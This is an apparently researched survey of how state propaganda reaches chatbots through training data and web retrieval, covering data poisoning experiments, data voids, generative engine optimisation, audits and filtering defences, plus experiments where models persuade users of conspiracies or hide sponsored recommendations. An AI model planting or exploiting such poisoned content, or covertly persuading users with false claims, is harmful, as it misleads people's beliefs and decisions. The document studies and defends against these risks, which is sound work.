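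The researchers first looked for text from the state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the articles and scored the overlap from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sequences). Because web pages contain menus and other extra text, the researchers counted any score of 0.2 or more as a match. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

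The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, where between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, which had presumably copied or quoted the text, so a count by web address misses most of the matching documents. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the public FineWeb datasets for pages from known state media outlets and found that these made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages. That happens to be 12% of 1.64%, although the datasets and the lists of outlets differ.

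In the second study, on commercial models, Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and counted near-copies of the other ten. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the common ones, which makes it less likely that the models were guessing endings they had never seen because official language is repetitive.

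In the third study, an experiment, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose training data had contained very little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, or ordinary web documents. They then fine-tuned each version on the same English instructions and asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether the new model or the original gave the answer more favourable to the government.

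After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese, against the 50% expected if the training had no effect. The other two kinds of text also raised the rate, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents still answered that it is autocratic. The effect partly carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese.

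In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that raters couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases, and in 52.8% when the question wasn't about China. With an LLM as the judge, the gap was wider in larger models. The answer to the Chinese-language question was judged more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

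The researchers had written those questions themselves, so for the fifth study they used 822 questions from real ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They found the same pattern.

The last study covered 37 other countries where at least 70% of an official language's speakers live. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, or the English ones were slightly more favourable. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues have published replications with newer ones on a companion website.

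### Which of these results are causal

Only the Llama experiment shows that state media changed a model's answers, because it is the only one in which the researchers controlled the training text. But they added the text at the end of pretraining, and all of it was state media, whereas the matching documents make up 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. They also used LoRA, which made poisoning far more effective than full training did in *PoisonForge*. A replication with Llama 3.1 makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one model, but it doesn't show that the effect would be as large in a commercial model.

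The other five studies are consistent with the same cause but don't prove it. A rival explanation is that Chinese text is more favourable to the government in general, because censors remove criticism and people living under censorship write carefully. This probably accounts for part of the gap, since ordinary web documents also shifted Llama somewhat. It would still be an effect of state control, but a developer couldn't fix it by removing propaganda, because the problem would be missing criticism.

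Another possibility is that developers' post-training works differently in different languages. The result for questions not about China, close to 50%, is evidence against the model simply being more polite in Chinese, but it doesn't rule out special caution about Chinese politics.

Countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in other ways. Some have less text on the web, and some have governments that may be genuinely popular with the people who write it. Waight and colleagues found that the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, and that it remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. These checks rule out fairly well that text in some languages is simply more positive overall, but they do very little to rule out real public opinion as the cause.

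English isn't a neutral reference point either. A gap between two answers doesn't show which one is more accurate.

The researchers acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six. State-controlled text is probably one cause of the gap in commercial chatbots, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains.

### Media control that was never aimed at models

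Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The Chinese government scripts newspaper articles for newspaper readers, and models learn from them because they are free, plentiful and widely copied. Publishing articles without aiming to change a model isn't poisoning, but the Pravda network's publishing would be if the American Sunlight Project is right about its purpose. DeepSeek's case differs from both because its developer is subject to Chinese regulation. Its R1 model gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions.

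Whether propaganda was aimed at models is a poor guide to whether it affects them. The campaign suspected of targeting models has about 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl, and no one has shown that it influenced any model through training. The media system that wasn't aimed at models has 3.1 million matching documents in one dataset, and such text changed models' answers in an experiment. Now that this is public, governments have a reason to influence models on purpose.

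Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and mostly spoken in one country. Li and colleagues found that state media supply a large share of FineWeb's pages in several languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Their figures also count independent public broadcasters, which supply 7.7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8% in Māori. The Pravda network also publishes in small languages, such as Welsh and Basque, where a few thousand pages would matter far more than in English, but no one seems to have measured the effect.

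Li and colleagues report that, among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying the two shares shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%. Their share of state media pages rose steeply after 2024, mostly because independent publishers blocked crawlers and their pages largely disappeared from the data. These figures use the 2025 classification for every year, which counts the US government's own broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

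Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, including lost income. But when they do, state-controlled outlets, which rarely charge readers, make up more of the news that crawlers can still collect.

### Filtering propaganda out of TildeOpen

The Latvian company Tilde tried to filter Russian propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues believe they are the first to filter LLM training data for this purpose.

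The developers first applied blocklists of web addresses to all languages. The lists included domains under EU sanctions and those of the Pravda network. The developers regard this step as a legal obligation because the EU has prohibited the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022.

The developers still found a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text, so they added a second step for that language alone. A program sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by which words tended to occur together. The developers then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

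The second step takes little effort, and it catches copies on sites that no blocklist includes. The 12% figure from CulturaX suggests that most copies are on such sites. But the step removes whole subjects, whether or not the text is true. It removes an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war along with a state broadcaster's, and it also removes histories of the Second World War. The developers argue that most Russian-language web text is produced under Russian law, so honest reporting on these subjects may be a small part of what they lost. The filter may also create a data void. If a few propaganda pages remain in other clusters, the Russian data contains less to contradict them. The model might make up for this with what it learns in Ukrainian or Latvian, but facts carry over only partly between languages.

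It is also unclear whether the filter worked. The developers tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation, but none of these tests would show whether its answers about the war differ from those of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

A more precise filter would have to judge each document, which is difficult even for people who agree on what to look for. For *SWARM* (2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether each one supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites carry such content too. The best LLM reached an F1 score of 0.73. Smaller models often mistook pages on the subject for pages that endorsed the narrative, so a filter built on them would tend to remove fact-checks.

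People also disagree about what to look for. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because it is so easily used to attack opposing media. A rule against false claims would miss most scripted news, which may be accurate sentence by sentence but slanted by what it leaves out. Excluding state-controlled outlets would remove Voice of America along with RT, and excluding sanctioned outlets would leave the decision to the governments that impose the sanctions.

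Tilde at least published its choices, so users can decide whether they agree with them. A developer could also keep the text but give it less weight, or pay independent publishers for their articles, which would help with the missing criticism too. None of this helps if the chatbot then finds the same text through a web search.

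## Planted pages that chatbots find by searching the web

Retrieval poisoning, which works through a chatbot's web searches, requires much less of an attacker than data poisoning does, because the planted page only has to be among the few pages that the system reads for one question. It doesn't have to pass a developer's filters or outweigh other documents over months of training.

### From the question to the answer

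Suppose a user asks whether the Harlan Bridge is safe. The model first decides whether to search, since it can answer many common questions from what it learned in training. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more queries, such as "Harlan Bridge inspection result". A search engine matches these against its index, a database of pages that its crawlers have already saved, and returns a ranked list. The system opens some of the top results and selects the passages that best fit the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with links. Some systems repeat this cycle several times to follow up on what they find.

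The links in a chatbot's answer are an imperfect record of the sources it used. The Global Disinformation Index, a group that tracks disinformation, had this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 5 for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The model searched in two ways, and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to infer from the wording of the answers which sources it had used.

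Data voids matter here because a page only has to rank above the other pages on its subject. If the system reads ten pages, a planted page about a famous bridge has to outrank thousands of others to be one of them. There may be only three pages on the web about the Harlan Bridge's inspection, so the system would read the planted one almost automatically. The wording of the question can also help. Someone who asks why the bridge failed its inspection is using the planted page's words, so the search engine will tend to rank that page higher.

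A model may still reject a planted passage after retrieving it. *RAG Security*, a project page from Lawrence Technological University, cites an experiment in which five coordinated documents made a model give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. It adds that a model tends to override a planted passage when it has learned the truth well in training, but few models will have learned anything about the Harlan Bridge. The 90% figure also leaves out the attacker's hardest step on the open web, getting a page into the search results.

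A planted page can reach a chatbot's answers much faster through web search than through training. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked ten chatbots whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Four said yes, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). One of them cited an article from the pro-Russian Pravda network dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results in March, when the article was at most a few weeks old. A developer would need far longer to train a model on that article and release it. The effect can also end as soon as the search system drops the page, unless another page in the results makes the same claim.

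### What the audits asked and counted

Published estimates of how often chatbots pass on Russian propaganda range from 5% to about 70%. They probably differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

The best-known figure, 33%, comes from the same NewsGuard audit. Its analysts tested the ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim.

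The 33% figure is not an estimate of what ordinary users would see, because 150 of the 450 prompts were requests for misinformation, which count as misuse rather than poisoning. Those requests may account for many of the 151 answers that repeated a claim, but not all of them, since six chatbots also accepted the false premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) checked NewsGuard's result in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. On one day in April 2025, they tested 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok through the ordinary web interfaces. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned falsehoods that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely matched very specific claims on Pravda sites. The researchers entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.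 Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30 with such links, one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its story among conflicting reports. A reader of those answers could easily mistake the site for a normal news outlet.

The false answers and the Pravda links came mostly from different chatbots. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, which works out to 14 of the 21 false answers, while Copilot produced nearly all the links. So most of Gemini's errors probably had a cause other than Pravda, such as other websites, its training, or a tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

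Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers as failures even when they flagged a claim as disinformation. The second criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard counts an answer as a debunk if it calls the claim misinformation, but as a failure if it repeats the claim and merely urges caution. The researchers' own, smaller study also has weaknesses. It covered four chatbots instead of ten, and it took place after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to some of the same claims. With so few prompts, adding one that fooled a single chatbot every time would have raised the number of false answers from 21 to 29.

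In *GEO for Geopolitics*, written for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It presents itself as a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine uses dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

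Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports a total of 3,000 answers from five models. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Adding the first two figures would overstate how often the models accepted the claims, because an answer can leave out the sanctions without accepting the claim.

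The Demos team tested at least some of the models through developer interfaces (APIs), which can give different answers from the public chatbots. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that its model in the study, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and was never the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product.

Other researchers count the sources that chatbots cite instead of false answers. In *Talking points*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Nearly 18% of the 300 answers cited a source linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found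 "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). Citing a state source can be harmless, since a good answer about Russia's position in peace talks might well cite the Russian foreign ministry.

The GDI test produced the highest rate because it covered only subjects on which mainstream media had published little or nothing. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers.

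| Audit | Answers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from 10 chatbots | 15 false claims, with a third of prompts asking for misinformation | 33.55% repeated the claim, sometimes with a caution |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 from 4 chatbots | 13 prompts, 10 of them on narrow claims | 5% supported the claim, 8% linked to Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 from 4 chatbots | 15 questions in five languages | 18% cited a source linked to the Russian state |
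| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 3,000 from 5 models | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 16.6% advanced the claim, 30.9% gave no warning about the source, 52% rejected it |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from 2 models | Claims in data voids | About 70% repeated the claim, 20% or 34% presented it as true |

Later tests don't clearly show whether chatbots are improving, because each used different claims and a lower figure could simply mean that the questions were easier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated more than 28% of false claims in January 2026, but the ten claims tested were about the news in general. In a NewsGuard test in April, the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to typical users' prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots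 did well in August on 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, but that the AI summaries some search engines show above their results were more concerning.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than LLM grooming does. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to the ten narrow prompts rather than the three about widely debunked falsehoods. They reason that if the network had successfully groomed chatbots, its sites would have appeared in response to every kind of prompt. Maristany de las Casas found only two Pravda links in the ISD test, which asked about broad subjects such as NATO and refugees.

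This is good evidence that bulk publishing has not made the network a general source for chatbots, but it doesn't rule out grooming. The experiments on planted beliefs suggest that accurate text offsets planted text in training too, so a campaign that did influence training would probably also show its effects on obscure subjects first. Counting links also reveals very little about training, because a link shows that the chatbot retrieved a page.

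Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations. An operator could publish in bulk to influence chatbots (grooming) but succeed only on topics nobody else has written about (data voids).

People can also create data voids on purpose. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. The Danish military denied that any such instructor existed. NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that the name had previously been linked only to an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant, and that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. She presents the case as deliberate exploitation of a void. Whatever the motive, inventing an event creates a void because reliable sources have had no reason to write about it.

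Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does so. The network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas they would expect an operation that targeted voids to concentrate on obscure stories. But a network that copies everything will also copy stories that other people invented, so it can fill a void without targeting it. Other operators do seem to have targeted voids. *SWARM* cites research from 2023 in which pro-Kremlin operations used them to push their own pages up search rankings.

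Small languages have more voids. Sadeghi points to tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. In the ISD test, which used five widely spoken languages, language made little difference.

The dispute affects how worried people should be. Alyukov and colleagues point out that before a chatbot repeats a planted claim, a user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail, which they think is unlikely in normal use. That may be true of a random question, but someone who has just seen a rumour about a dead Danish pilot on social media might ask exactly that kind of question. Only the companies know how often this happens, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregated data.

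### Telling retrieval from training

When a chatbot's answer includes the claim that the Harlan Bridge failed its inspection, the claim could have come from a page it just retrieved, its training data or the premise of the question, or the model could have made it up. A link to the planted page makes it more likely that the claim came from that page but doesn't prove it, since the model might have given the same answer without the page.

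Miller attributes the Demos study's results to planted pages that models retrieve. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, objects that the models could have learned the claims in training and that the researchers never checked. This is the post's best point, and it also applies to NewsGuard's statement that Russian propaganda has "infected" chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues can't separate the two causes either, because they tested ready-made chatbots with their usual search features.

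Three comparisons could show whether a false claim comes from search results or training data. The simplest is to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off. Testers can also leave search on and remove the suspected pages from the results. Finally, they can turn search off and compare models whose training data ends before and after the claim first appeared. The table shows made-up results for the Harlan Bridge. The questions are neutral, so the model has no false premise to accept.

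| Test | False answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search on | 40 |
| Search on, planted pages removed from the results | 14 |
| Search off | 12 |
| Search off, older model trained before the pages appeared | 4 |

Here, retrieving the planted pages adds 26 percentage points to the rate of false answers, and other search results add about 2. The remaining 12 false answers don't depend on search. The older model gives 4 of them without having seen the pages, so training on the planted text could account for at most about 8 of the 12.

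These comparisons also have weaknesses. Two models with different training dates usually differ in many other ways, so testers should also ask about subjects on which nobody planted anything. If the newer model does worse on those too, the planted text is probably not the reason. The effects of training and search may also not be additive, because a model trained on text containing the claim may be more likely to repeat it after retrieving a page that makes the same claim.

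The government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute ranks dozens of models on how well they resist Russian strategic narratives, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The models answer questions in English, Estonian and Russian without web search or other outside help. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, and recent Claude models took six of the top ten places. Because the models can't search the web during the test, the ranking doesn't measure how they behave when they read propaganda pages.

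In *Friend or Foe*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) isolated the effect of fine-tuning by comparing four open models that share a base, Google's Gemma 3. They asked the models about ten contested subjects, such as Crimea and the massacre at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the model fine-tuned for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one fine-tuned for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly. Neither web search nor a bias toward the country a model was made for can explain this result.

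GDI came closest to testing the effect of removing sources. It compared 34 pairs of answers from Claude, one with an exclusion list of 191 sites and one without. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet similar numbers of answers agreed with the claim, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The same claims may have been available on other sites, or the answers may not have depended on the listed ones. But a fall of ten percentage points could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

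### Paying for a place in the answer

Companies have commercial reasons to influence what chatbots retrieve. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and arranging web content so that chatbots are more likely to find, cite or summarise it. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to raise a page's position in search results. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the GEO business and cites a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034.

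Much of this is harmless. A kettle maker that puts accurate specifications on a clear page helps both the chatbot and its users. The practice becomes manipulation when a company hides its role. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that the industry creates new content for LLMs and edits existing material through sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. A popular discussion page can come up in searches for many related questions, so one misleading comment there could affect many answers.

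In China, sellers offer such services openly on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*. A three-month subscription costs between about $520 and $4,765. One provider said it had served over 200 clients and guaranteed a place among the top three on any AI platform. This guarantee is a sales promise and poor evidence of what the service achieves. Somewhat better evidence comes from researchers at the security company Lasso, who showed that GEO can promote false content, according to *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026).

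Miller thinks that states could easily use the same skills as these companies, but does not accuse the companies of working for governments. In the Demos study, the models cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links on a group of sites that reinforced each other. Such a group can make one source look like many, which would mislead a chatbot that simply counts how many pages agree.

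The evidence that the group designed its pages for chatbots is weaker. Demos found that 98% of the pages it checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. According to the flyingpenguin post, however, a common WordPress plugin applies this setting by default, and Demos' own page about the report has it too. If so, the setting is almost no evidence of intent. The group might still have optimised its pages in other ways, and the models did cite them, whatever the reason.

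### Blocking, ranking and warning

The most direct defence is a blocklist that keeps known propaganda sites out of the search results. It takes effect immediately, without retraining, and GDI's test shows it can remove the listed sites almost completely. But developers don't seem to apply even the obvious lists consistently. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

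A bigger problem, as with training data, is that the same text appears elsewhere. During the ISD test, ChatGPT's answers in Italian, Spanish and German cited an RT article that it had found on an Azerbaijani site. NewsGuard reported in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same kinds of claims from other propaganda sources. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting the sites directly in March 2025, then began to use the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. Copilot can't have stopped entirely, since it produced nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found in April.

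The blocklist tested on the *SWARM* search results combined four public lists. It caught 35% of the pages that supported a Russian narrative, and only 43% of the pages it flagged supported one. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had hurt Europe more than Russia. Many people would not want a chatbot to hide that article, so a low catch rate on this test isn't always a fault.

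NewsGuard tested a system that combines source ratings with fact-checks. The system draws only on publishers NewsGuard considers reliable, and when a question or answer matches a known false claim, it gives the model NewsGuard's rebuttal. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of their answers to 30 prompts, while the protected system repeated none.

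That result is less impressive than it looks. NewsGuard sells both datasets, and it compared its system with ten other chatbots when it should have compared the same model with and without the data. The fact-checks also gave the model rebuttals of known false claims, so the test shows that a model can use a correct answer when given one. It doesn't show how the system would handle a new false claim that nobody has checked, which is the harder case in a data void.

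Search systems can also rank reliable or independent sources higher, which helps when good pages exist but appear too far down the list. If the only pages about the Harlan Bridge are planted, a planted page will come first in any ranking. The system would need a minimum standard for sources, and if no page met it, the system would tell the user that it found no reliable source.

Warnings let users see a claim and know how weakly it is supported. GDI asked both models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that appeared only on sites aligned with the Russian state. Claude reported the claim, named the Russian defence ministry as its source, and said it could find no independent confirmation. That is probably better than a refusal, since users may have good reason to want to know what the ministry said. GDI asked Mistral eight times, and it variously denied the claim,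 reported it with a warning, reported it without one, and stated it as fact. Warnings that appear only sometimes could even mislead users, who might assume that an answer without one is reliable.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could detect data voids and pass a warning to the chatbot. Some search engines already show banners for such queries, though inconsistently. The researchers also want search companies to work with news organisations to fill voids before someone else does. For a chatbot that searches, a single accurate page may be enough to fill a void. If the town publishes the Harlan Bridge's inspection report online, chatbots can use it as soon as search engines index it. But nobody can publish a correction to an invented event in advance, so for stories like that of the Danish pilot, the chatbot has to handle the void until someone checks the claim.

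## How far false or slanted answers change users' minds

Audits measure how often a chatbot repeats a false claim, but not how many people believe the claim. To measure changes in belief, researchers ask people for their views before and after they use a chatbot, and usually compare any change with that in people who had a neutral conversation or none.

A poisoned chatbot could turn someone against the Harlan Bridge by saying once that the bridge failed inspection, by arguing the point over several turns, or by wording its answers so that another route sounds better. Most of the large experiments tested arguments, but poisoning probably produces single statements and slanted wording more often.

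### A single false statement

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an LLM for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an LLM with a record of wrong advice persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the unreliable LLM persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

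In another of their experiments, some participants got only a one-line hint with the LLM's answer. Hints persuaded people much less than conversations did, but people were no better at resisting false hints than true ones.

The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge to check the advice against. This is similar to asking a chatbot about an obscure bridge, but usually not to asking about a famous event.

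Users can also pick up a false detail while thinking about something else. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) compared ways of interviewing witnesses to a robbery. The rate of false memories was 36.4% with a chatbot that planted misleading details, such as the robbers arriving by car, compared with 26.8% with a chatbot that followed a fixed script and 21.6% with a survey. The first chatbot also confirmed witnesses' mistakes and elaborated on them, which may explain some of the difference.

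### Arguments over several turns

In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average setup, agreement with the position rose by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group.

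Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by about 7 points. A conversation with the same model moved them 41% more for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

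The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the user added less than half a point. About 19% of the claims were inaccurate, rising to almost 30% in the most persuasive setups. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive, so false claims apparently work about as well as true ones.

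Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. In 2024, over 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average effect of political advertising.

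The effect on planned votes was similar in size. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The effects were larger in Canada (8 to 10 points) and Poland (6 to 9 points), perhaps because American voters had already heard more about their candidates.

These experiments were about opinions. The best evidence on false beliefs comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026). Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an LLM argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it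 argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had almost the same effects.

Participants did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. They rated it about as unbiased as the model that argued against the theory, and they thought its arguments were stronger. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more.

The effect varied widely among newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

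### Slanted wording and recommendations

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an early experiment on influence without open argument, in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and they were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. When the suggestions matched their own view, 10% of participants noticed the slant, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it.

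A follow-up, *Reactive Writers* (2026), suggests how this may happen. Participants accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. The researchers caution that their evidence isn't strictly causal.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied a situation closer to ordinary chatbot use. They asked 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, to learn about two obscure political topics from a chatbot and then to divide a city's budget with its help. The researchers had given the chatbot a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, without telling participants. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points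 and raised education by 5.0. The effect on opinions was less consistent. In three of eight comparisons, the slanted chatbot changed opinions no more than the neutral one, perhaps because participants already agreed with its slant.

Strong views may offer some protection against a chatbot's influence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot that hid its aim shifted moderates' views, while people with strong views tended to resist or to shift the other way.

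*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested product recommendations by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of books each participant named as promoted that really were, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

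| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

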